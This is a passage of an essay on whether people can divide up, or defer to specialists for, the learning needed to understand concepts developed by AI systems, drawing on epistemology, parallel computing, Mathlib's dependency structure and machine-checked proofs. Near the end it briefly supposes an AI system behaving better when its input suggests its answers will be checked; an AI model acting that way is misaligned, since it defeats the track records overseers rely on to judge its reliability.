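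A trial of this proposal would need to test users after the model stopped helping them. In the Turkish study, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less. Someone learning an unfamiliar machine concept would find it even harder to tell, since they could not check their understanding against a textbook or with a human expert.

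## Can a group divide the learning among its members?

No doctor knows all of medicine, but the staff of a large hospital together know much of it. The second reply to the prerequisite depth argument is that groups might hold machine concepts in the same way. If a missing set has 400 concepts and each takes 20 hours to learn, one person needs 8,000 hours. Ten people learning 40 concepts each could apparently finish in 800 hours.

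Dividing the learning works for 400 unrelated concepts. When the concepts depend on one another, someone learning their fortieth may need the other 39, and perhaps also the 360 that colleagues have learned. The reply therefore depends on how much people can do with concepts that only their colleagues understand.

### Sharing words and sharing out research

The philosopher Hilary Putnam writes in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both is much the same, a common deciduous tree, but when he says "elm" he still means elms, because other speakers can tell the trees apart. Similarly, someone who wants a gold wedding ring needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know how to test the metal, since an expert can do that if there is any doubt. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes several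 people to operate, rather than a hammer, which takes one.

The ring wearer's use of "gold" is black-box use, and it works because somebody has learned to test for gold. Putnam also describes a case without experts. In 1750, nobody knew enough chemistry to distinguish water from an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same. A machine concept that nobody has learned is in a similar position. People could name it and use the name, but no human could settle a doubtful case until at least one person had learned the concept.

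The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses a similar name for a different problem, that of how a scientific community should distribute its researchers among rival methods. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all choose X-ray crystallography because they agree it is more promising than guesswork with models, and they still haven't found the structure. The community would have done better if some of them had tried guessing with models.

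In one version of Kitcher's model, the best number of people to assign to the better method is:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *N* is the number of chemists, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly a method's chance of success approaches that limit as people join. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods will work. With 20 chemists, *k* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the community does best by putting 13 people on the first method and seven on the second. Its chance of success is then 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all 20 choose the first.

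The seven model builders have no less to learn than the other 13, so Kitcher's result does not shorten anyone's path. Dividing the research could help people find a short path, since several teams might try different ways of explaining the same machine concept. Even this benefit is disputed. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that Weisberg and Muldoon's later, more elaborate model fails to show that dividing research this way helps a community gain knowledge.

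### Total work and the longest chain

Programmers who split a calculation among several processors have to consider which steps depend on others. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a set of University of Washington course notes, defines the work of a calculation as the time it takes on one processor, and its span as the time it takes on an unlimited number. The longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it determines the span. With *p* processors, the time can't be less than either the work divided by *p* or the span.

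Suppose the 400 concepts form 40 levels of ten, and every concept above the bottom level needs all ten on the level below. The work is 8,000 hours. The longest chain has 40 concepts, so the span is 800 hours.

| Learners | Work divided by learners (hours) | Longest chain (hours) | Least possible time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
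| 100 | 80 | 800 | 800 |

Ten people still need at least 800 hours, and adding another 90 would not reduce that minimum. The largest speed-up possible with any number of learners is the work divided by the span, which is ten in this case. If the 400 concepts were independent, 400 people could learn them all in 20 hours, but a second person would save no time if the concepts formed a single chain.

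These limits are optimistic even for computers. Moreno Maza's lecture slides, *Multithreaded Parallelism and Performance Measures*, present them under the assumption that communication between processors adds no overhead.

### What people can hand over

People cannot pass understanding to each other the way processors pass results, and this difference matters more than communication overhead. When one processor finishes a sum, it sends the answer to another, which can use the number without repeating the sum. A person who has spent 20 hours learning a concept can give a colleague a name, a formula or a set of instructions, but the colleague still has to do the rest of the learning.

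Suppose each of the ten people learns one concept on each of the 40 levels. To learn a concept on the second level, each of them needs all ten from the first, but has learned only one. If they have to understand the other nine, and the same is true at every level, then anyone who reaches a concept at the top must learn 391 concepts. That takes 7,820 hours, so belonging to a group saves almost no time.

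If members can instead use their colleagues' concepts as black boxes without any extra learning, each person needs to learn only 40 concepts, which takes 800 hours. But learning to use a black box usually takes time. If each one takes two hours, the 351 that a specialist needs as prerequisites add 702 hours, for a total of 1,502.

A surveyor uses the sine function this way to work out the height of a tower. The surveyor has to know that the sine relates an angle of a right triangle to the lengths of two of its sides, but not how a calculator computes the sine. The method works for every right triangle, and anyone who doubts it can check it against a tower of known height.

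Doctors in the 1950s gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses based on body weight. A newborn's liver breaks the drug down much more slowly than an adult's, so the drug built up in their blood and some of them died. Doctors could use the dosing rule without understanding why it worked for the kinds of patients they had tested it on, but they needed to know how the body gets rid of the drug to see that the rule might fail for newborns.

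A black box is therefore safest in familiar conditions, or where mistakes show up quickly. Someone who must judge whether an AI system will behave well in new conditions is more like the doctor than the surveyor, and needs to understand more of the missing set.

A group can also use black boxes to divide a single chain. One person could learn the first 20 levels and pass the twentieth concept to a second person, who uses it as a black box and learns the remaining 20. Each needs about 400 hours instead of 800. But neither can follow the whole chain, and if the first person's instructions leave out a condition, the second can't notice. Such mistakes are easier to catch if the parts overlap. For example, four people could divide 40 levels so that each learns 13 and shares four with each neighbour. Each would then need 260 hours, instead of 200 without the overlap.

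### Sharing out a library of mathematics

Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, shows what these limits might look like in a real subject. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 308,129 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 7,563 files. Before checking a file, a computer must process the file's imports, which are the other files it depends on. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much time the library's maintainers could save by checking files on many processors at once.

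Li and colleagues report that the critical path, the chain of files that takes longest to process, has 161 files, and that unlimited processors would make processing Mathlib 22.4 times faster. But they obtain that speed-up by dividing 7,563 by 161, which gives about 47. They also report that the longest chain of imports has 153 steps, or 154 files, so the same network can't contain a path of 161. Using 154 files, the speed-up would be about 49. If people could learn Mathlib file by file and divide the files among themselves as computers do, the chain would allow at most a few dozen people to be useful on average.

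Li and colleagues sort the library's files into 154 layers by dependency. The widest layer has 1,433 files, while the median layer has 25. The widest consists of files that no other file imports. Hundreds of specialists could each learn a different one, but they would need much of the same material from the layers below. The longest chain of dependencies begins with a result about prime numbers, passes through measure theory, topology and logic, and ends in a programming utility that no mathematician would need to learn.

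Someone who only uses a theorem can skip concepts that appear in its proof but not in its statement. Of the 8.4 million direct dependencies between declarations, 43.9 per cent come only from proofs, 8.1 per cent only from statements and 48.0 per cent from both. Users could ignore the first group, but this doesn't mean they have 43.9 per cent less to learn, because a concept they skip in one place may appear in a statement elsewhere. In addition, Lean inserts 74.2 per cent of all the dependencies automatically, and many of these concern things as simple as what a plus sign means.

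Li and colleagues also measure roughly how many layers of definitions someone would have to unfold to check what a statement says. The median is 7 and the maximum is 60. With proofs included, their longest chain of declarations has 84 steps, while Aksenov and colleagues, who define depth differently, count about 300 levels. Someone who treats proofs as black boxes may therefore have a fairly short path to a typical statement, but a long one to the deepest.

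The chain of files is nearly twice as long as the chain of declarations because each import brings in a whole file, even if the author needs only one line of it. For the median import, the importing file uses 1.6 per cent of what becomes available. Universities create similar artificial depth by requiring a whole course when students need only one chapter of it. A group that divided the learning concept by concept could avoid some of this, although its members would have to know in advance which concepts they needed.

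Specialists who divided the library by subject would still need one another's results. About half of all dependencies between declarations cross from one named topic to another. When Li and colleagues divide the library into 10,097 smaller topics, 58 per cent of them belong to a single cluster in which every topic depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. No specialist could finish a topic in this cluster without using results from the others. People could still learn the declarations in order, because individual declarations never depend on one another in a loop.

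### The cost of working together

Specialists who depend on one another have to spend time explaining, asking and checking. In 1992, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that these coordination costs often limit specialisation more than the size of the market does. In the central relation of their model, output per person is:

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

*B* is the benefit of specialising, which grows with the number of people in the team, *n*, and with the general knowledge available, *H*. *C* is the cost of coordinating the team. A team should grow until the benefit of one more member equals the extra cost of coordination. Because more knowledge increases the benefit of specialising, it also raises the best team size, which fits Jones's finding that teams of inventors have grown.

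The same trade-off applies to learning. Suppose a group has to learn independent concepts that would take one person 8,000 hours, and each member must also spend 20 hours with every other member to learn how to use that person's part. With *n* people, each spends 8,000 / *n* hours learning concepts and 20 × (*n* − 1) hours coordinating. The time per person is lowest with 20 people, at 780 hours, and rises to 980 hours with either 10 or 40.

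If the amount to learn doubles to 16,000 hours, the best group size rises to 28, and each member needs about 1,110 hours, only about 42 per cent more than before. This is the strongest point in favour of the reply, but it depends on the concepts being independent. If the extra knowledge lay in a chain that was twice as long, anyone who had to learn the whole chain would need twice as many hours.

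Members of a group don't all have to talk to one another, however. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano described an organisation in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists. A specialist has limited time, so the number of workers one specialist can support is:

workers per specialist = 1 / (*h* × share of problems the workers can't solve)

Each worker meets one problem per period, and *h* is the fraction of a period that a specialist needs to deal with one question. If *h* is a tenth and workers solve 80 per cent of problems themselves, a specialist can support 50 workers. If new machine concepts make the problems less familiar, so that workers solve only half of them, a specialist can support only 20. The group then needs two and a half times as many specialists, and their subject has also become harder to learn.

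In Garicano's model, specialists can learn to solve rare problems without learning to solve the common ones. This suits a repair firm, where someone can learn to fix an unusual pump without knowing every ordinary one. But in a chain of prerequisites, the specialist has to learn the lower levels as well. The hierarchy still greatly reduces how much most people have to learn, but it helps the people at the top much less.

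Somebody also has to combine what the specialists know. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models research laboratories, each with a leader who divides a fixed amount of attention among projects. With the paper's benchmark values, doubling the research work done under one leader raises the laboratory's output by only about 52 per cent, because the leader's attention does not double.

Fourie expects AI to enlarge research teams at first, by making projects cheaper, and then to shrink them in fields where it can do nearly all the work. He finds no detectable effect on team size in data up to 2025, so this is still a forecast. If he is right, AI systems would hold some of the knowledge that a group's members used to hold, and there would be fewer people to share the learning. He also warns that researchers may develop their judgement by doing the routine work that AI takes over. If so,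 a laboratory that saves learning time now could later have no one able to lead it.

### Learning to talk to specialists

People who link specialists may not need to learn everything the specialists know. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a middle level that they call interactional expertise. Someone who has it can discuss a subject fluently with its practitioners, understand their disagreements and ask sensible questions, but can't do the work. For example, a good project manager at a telescope may be able to discuss a mirror with the optical engineers but not design one.

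Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists as a sociologist, and in 2006 he and one of the physicists each wrote answers to seven questions about the subject. Nine other researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

This evidence comes from only one person and seven questions, but it suggests that people can learn to discuss a field without being able to contribute to it. The time this saves is harder to estimate, because Collins had by then followed the field, on and off, for more than thirty years. If learning to discuss a concept took five hours instead of the 20 needed to learn it fully, a specialist in the earlier example would need 2,555 hours to learn 40 concepts fully and the other 351 well enough to discuss them. That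 is far less than the 7,820 hours needed to learn them all fully, but still more than three times the 800 hours for the chain alone.

Interactional expertise also comes from long conversation with people who already practise the subject. For a new machine concept, the only possible conversation partner might be an AI system.

### The classification of the finite simple groups

Mathematicians have already divided up the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is so long that probably nobody has read all of it. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

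About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. Their proof is between 10,000 and 15,000 pages long, spread across several hundred articles, most of them published between the 1950s and the 1980s. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for completing it, which helped specialists choose different parts to work on. He announced in 1983 that the proof was complete.

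Each specialist had checked some of the articles, but no one person is known to have checked them all and confirmed that they fitted together. One part, on quasithin groups, relied on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages. Other mathematicians had by then been using the theorem for about twenty years while its proof was incomplete.

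The list turned out to be correct, and mathematicians can use it well without knowing how it was proved. To prove that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group, for example, they checked the families and exceptions on the list. They needed to know a lot about those groups, but not how Gorenstein and the others had shown that there were no more. Only the few specialists who worked on that question were likely to notice the gap.

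The specialists were growing old. In the 1980s, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof. They hoped to fit it into about 5,000 pages and explain it well enough for newcomers to learn. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. By 2023, Lyons and Solomon were in their seventies, and they and their younger collaborators had published ten volumes but had not finished.

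The original proof is short enough for one person to read. If a trained reader needed an hour per page, which is only a guess, reading it would take between five and seven and a half years of full-time work. The second-generation proof would take two and a half. Division of labour got the theorem proved, but it left nobody with a strong reason to learn the whole proof. Few people want to spend years of a career checking a theorem that everybody already accepts, and anyone who did would first need the training.

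A group also has to replace the knowledge it loses when members leave. Suppose ten specialists each hold a part that nobody else knows, each has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces them. After ten years, the chance that the group still has all ten parts is about 13 per cent. With two people for each part, the chance rises to about 71 per cent, but the group has to do twice as much learning.

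### Wider subjects and longer chains

In the example with black boxes, a specialist who learns one concept on each of 40 levels, and spends two hours learning to use each of the others, needs 1,502 hours. If each level has 20 concepts instead of ten, the specialist needs 2,282 hours, or 52 per cent more. If the number of levels doubles instead, the specialist needs 3,022 hours, about twice the original total.

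Better instructions for using colleagues' concepts would help in both cases. If the instructions took no time to learn, doubling the width wouldn't add to the specialist's learning time, but doubling the depth would still raise it from 800 hours to 1,600. Dividing the learning therefore reduces the breadth each person has to learn, but it doesn't shorten the longest chain of prerequisites that somebody has to learn. If that chain takes longer than a working life to learn, a group can reach the end of it only by passing concepts from one person to the next as black boxes, and no member will understand the whole chain.

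## Is it enough to defer to specialists?

Most people who rely on a machine concept may never need to learn it. Patients take medicines on a doctor's word, and doctors accept the results of clinical trials without redoing the statistics. According to the third reply to the prerequisite depth argument, people can treat machine concepts the same way. If 50 specialists each spend ten years learning a concept and everyone else trusts them, humanity spends only 500 years of study on it in total.

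For this to work, other people must be able to tell which specialists to trust, and somebody must be able to become one.

### Hardwig on relying on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher Hardwig argues that deference is often rational. He believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence. He also believes relativity is correct, although he struggled with first-year calculus and might never be able to follow the evidence for it.

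In Hardwig's formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has done the necessary research. Finding this out does not strengthen the evidence for the claim itself.

Hardwig thinks B's belief is rational even if B could never understand A's reasons. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Laypeople can raise objections, but Hardwig thinks they should let the expert judge them, unless they have reason to suspect the expert is biased or lying.

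Scientists defer to one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

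This supports the reply, but Hardwig adds the condition that a chain of people who each trust the next must end with someone who has the evidence. For a machine concept, that has to be a specialist who has learned the missing set, or a team whose members have learned it between them.

### Choosing between experts

Hardwig accepts that laypeople may have no rational way to decide when the best experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is a little more hopeful. He asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other, and discusses five kinds of evidence:

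1. the arguments the experts give for their views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including any degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

All five are weaker when only a few people have learned a machine concept, and they learned it recently from the AI system whose work they now assess.

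Novices usually can't judge an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, polished answer may reflect only skill in debate. A specialist with help from an AI system could give a polished answer to almost any objection.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement gives a novice no further reason to believe the guru.

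Suppose that 90 per cent of an AI system's claims in some field are true. A specialist who learned the field independently approves 95 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. If this specialist approves a claim, the chance that it is true rises to 98.8 per cent. A second specialist learned the field from the system and shares many of its mistakes, so this specialist approves 95 per cent of the true claims but 80 per cent of the false ones. Their approval raises the chance to only 91.4 per cent. Approval from nine colleagues who had the same training and approved exactly the same claims would not raise it further.

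Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. But the first people to learn a new machine concept would have no human examiner.

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Specialists in a company's AI system may well work for that company or depend on it for access. Even independent specialists have spent years learning concepts that could become worthless if the system turned out to be badly flawed.

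Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly, novices can infer that the person has some special competence. They can then extend some trust to the people this expert has trained.

A newly trained specialist has no such record. Novices could rely on the AI teacher's record instead, but then the specialist's opinion adds little to the AI's own. Specialists could build a record by making predictions without the AI's help and letting other people score the predictions. This would work well in subjects where results come quickly and laypeople can recognise them.

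### Chains of specialists

Many practical decisions depend on several fields at once. In his 2015 book *The Great Endarkenment*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that specialists have become unable to judge one another's work. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) gives the example of shielding for a nuclear reactor. The argument for a particular kind of shielding might start from premises in particle physics, use chemistry to draw inferences from them, and reach its conclusion in nuclear engineering.

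Fields differ in their vocabulary and their standards for a good argument, so nobody can check every step of an argument that spans many of them. A chemist might not notice that a physicist's result has an exception that matters for the reactor. Even low error rates add up. If an argument depends on results from ten fields, and each result independently has a 98 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about an 82 per cent chance of being sound.

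Schliesser (2023) notes in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* that Millgram wrote just before the breakthroughs in machine learning became widely known. Schliesser argues that if Millgram is right, our reliance on machines whose inner workings we cannot follow is making the problem worse.

Nguyen answers that some fields have a litmus test, a kind of success that outsiders can recognise. Passengers can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes seldom fall out of the sky. Fields also overlap, so people can extend their trust from one to another. If reactors work, outsiders have some reason to trust nuclear engineers, who know enough physics to vouch for the physicists they rely on. If all the fields that draw on some theory began to fail their tests, outsiders would have reason to stop trusting the theory.

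In his reply *Are you Serious?*, Millgram (2018) objects that outsiders can't tell which specialists deserve credit for a success. A working reactor doesn't show that string theorists are doing good work, and only physicists are likely to know which parts of physics the engineers use. He suggests looking at all the fields that depend on a given source. If several have similar problems, investigators could start with the nearest field they all draw on.

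The philosopher Heather Douglas proposes that experts should have to explain themselves to nonspecialists when outsiders can't easily see whether their work succeeds. Millgram doubts this would be enough. When he presents a philosophical argument to a class, the students keep finding objections until he tells them to stop, but knowing which ones are serious takes long experience.

The best answer to Millgram is to rely on specialists' track records and on checks by others whose competence overlaps with theirs, so that nobody has to understand the whole chain. Schliesser adds that neighbouring fields develop simplified shared languages, and that many fields use the same general methods, such as game theory. But a new machine concept may have few practical uses to test it by, and no neighbouring specialists who know enough to vouch for it. More people would have to learn part of the missing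 set to create that overlap, and deference was supposed to spare them that learning.

### Longer training and fewer checkers

Deferring to specialists greatly reduces the number of people who have to learn a machine concept, but each specialist still has to learn all of its prerequisites. As the chain of prerequisites grows longer, specialists have less time left to use what they have learned, and fewer people finish the training.

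Suppose one person a year starts training in a subject, 40 years before retirement. Each year 5 per cent of trainees drop out, and those who complete their training work as specialists until they retire. Half of the specialists help produce the results that need checking, so only the other half can check them independently.

| Years of training | Years left to work | Trainees who finish | Specialists at any time | Independent checkers |
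|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60% | 18 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 36% | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 21% | 2 | 1 |

A full-time student climbs 50 levels a year on the ladder from the earlier calculations, so the three rows correspond to depths of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. When the depth triples, each specialist has a third as much time to work, and the number of independent checkers falls from nine to one, which leaves nobody to catch that checker's mistakes.

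More people could train, but the number needed rises quickly as training gets longer. To keep nine independent checkers when training takes 30 years, more than eight people would have to start each year, and only about one in five would finish. About 130 people would be in training at any time, compared with about eight when training takes ten years.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have already faced a claim that very few people say they can follow. The abc conjecture is, roughly, that when two whole numbers *a* and *b* have no common factor, their sum *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* and *c*. For example, 5 + 27 = 32 involves the primes 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, so here *c* is slightly larger.

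In September 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the conjecture. They use a theory he developed, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). According to *Latest on abc*, a 2017 post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, readers have to work through nearly 500 pages to reach the crucial step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The corollary depends on a theorem that takes five and a half pages to state, and the theorem's proof essentially consists of the claim that everything follows immediately from the definitions and earlier references.

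Go Yamashita's own account of the proof runs to about 400 pages, but its proof of the same theorem is just as short. A few people close to Mochizuki said they understood the argument but had little success explaining it to others.

In 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, who had discussed the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto, reported a serious gap in the argument for Corollary 3.12. They had simplified the theory by treating certain copies of the same mathematical object as identical. Mochizuki replied that this simplification removed something essential.

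Two years later, according to a 2020 post on the same blog (also titled *Latest on abc*), two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that a journal published by his institute would print the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. Kiran Kedlaya, who had put considerable effort into trying to verify the proof, said other mathematicians' opinions had not changed much either.

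The mathematician Kirti Joshi takes a third position. Joshi thinks Mochizuki's theory is a special case of a broader one, and that Mochizuki left out something essential that Joshi's own work supplies. *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (Joshi, 2025) gives a reading list for people who want to understand just the outlines of the claimed proof. The list begins with a textbook treatment of an older theory of surfaces, and then the proof of a related result in geometry. An outsider who wanted to judge between Mochizuki, his critics and Joshi would therefore have a lot to learn first.

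Goldman's kinds of evidence favour the critics but don't settle the matter. Both sides include highly qualified mathematicians. Most of the people who say they understand the proof are close to Mochizuki, so their agreement may not be independent. His position at the journal also makes its approval less convincing.

The dispute is weaker evidence about prerequisite depth, because if the argument really has a gap, no amount of study would enable anyone to follow it. But fourteen years after the papers appeared, other mathematicians still have no agreed group of specialists to defer to.

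Computer verification might eventually settle the question. The ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan is running the LANA Project, which aims to check IUT in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The project acknowledges that mathematicians have yet to reach a consensus on the theory. Mochizuki's April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), includes skeletal Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. He values Lean for communicating the theory as well as verifying it. The code isn't yet a complete proof, so the claim remains unsettled.

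### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean checks a proof with a short program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from basic logical rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the result without trusting the author or following the argument. This meets Hardwig's condition in an unusual way, because the chain of trust ends in evidence that any computer can check again.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is an extreme case. It has about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said he was presenting the argument before he had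 mastered much of the mathematics around it. His work with the AI system Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at an hour per page would take 125 years of full-time work.

The groups that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof the day after the announcement. They used several checking programs, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one was unlikely to affect the others. One program accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news item.

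These checks are much more reliable than a specialist's word, but they can go wrong. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct, but someone who read the minus sign in the usual way would draw a false conclusion from it.

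For the Riemann hypothesis, the person who ran several of the checks, named Sutherland in the Japanese report, confirmed that the proof was about the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. He also confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard assumptions and did not assume the hypothesis itself.

The people checking this statement had a great advantage, because mathematicians have studied the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 and know well what it means. Understanding it takes far fewer concepts than understanding the proof. But if an AI system proved a theorem about one of its own concepts, people would have to learn that concept to know what the system had proved. Machine-checked proof therefore lets people skip the prerequisites for following an argument, but they still need the prerequisites for understanding its conclusion.

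Few subjects outside mathematics allow this kind of checking, because it requires someone to state the assumptions and the conclusion exactly. Programmers can do so for some software, and Lean's website lists projects on economic theory and cryptographic protocols. But a proof that a protocol is secure covers only the kinds of attack its assumptions allow for, and someone must still find out whether real attackers are limited to those. Doctors have no axioms from which to prove that a drug is safe, and no one has a definition of harm exact enough for a computer to prove that an AI system will never cause any.

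### Deferring to the AI system

People could also defer to the AI system instead of to human specialists. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. An AI system that is accurate enough could meet this definition, if the information it stores counts as belief.

Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, hold that people who lack expertise in a subject should set aside their own judgement and believe what identifiable experts tell them. If an AI system is such an expert, people should accept its claims even when they would have reached a different conclusion themselves. But they would first need good reason to believe that it is an expert.

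One objection to deferring to an AI system is that it may not reason as people do. Millgram calls specialists with different standards of argument "logical aliens", and the term fits an AI system with unfamiliar concepts at least as well. Nguyen replies that he trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant doesn't think as he does. By the same reasoning, people can defer to an AI system with very strange concepts if they have good evidence that it is reliable.

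They have to get most of that evidence from track records. The system's explanations provide little of it, because they may be fluent whether or not they are right. Agreement between several copies of a system also adds little, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

If people check 300 of a system's answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 1 per cent. About ten of every 1,000 unchecked answers could still be wrong, even if the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones, as the calculation assumes. But people can check only answers that they can understand or whose consequences they can observe, so they are most likely to leave out the claims that depend on the longest chains of prerequisites. The record would be even more misleading if the system behaved better when its input suggested that people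 would check the answer.

### Knowing that a claim is true and understanding why

Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig has no idea what a quark is, but he can confirm that the physicist's credentials are unsurpassed. On one view he considers, he then knows that the claim is true without understanding it. Someone who learned what the words meant would understand the claim, but might still not know why it is true.

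Knowing that a claim is true is often enough. Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis to prove other theorems without understanding Alpöge's proof, as long as they understand the hypothesis itself.

Understanding why matters more when conditions change, as the chloramphenicol deaths show. Nguyen describes a similar weakness in beliefs people accept purely on authority. Someone who memorised from a textbook that egg yolks are unhealthy wouldn't change their mind when new evidence appeared. They could ask an expert again, but only if they realised something might have changed.

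People also need to understand why a result holds if they want to extend it, repair it or teach it properly. Alpöge wants to understand his whole proof and rewrite it so that people can read it.

A company that uses an AI system to sort invoices may need to know only that the system sorted thousands of checked invoices correctly. But neither a track record nor a machine-checked proof is likely to explain why the system has behaved well. To judge how it will behave in situations nobody has tested, at least a few people would have to learn the concepts it uses.
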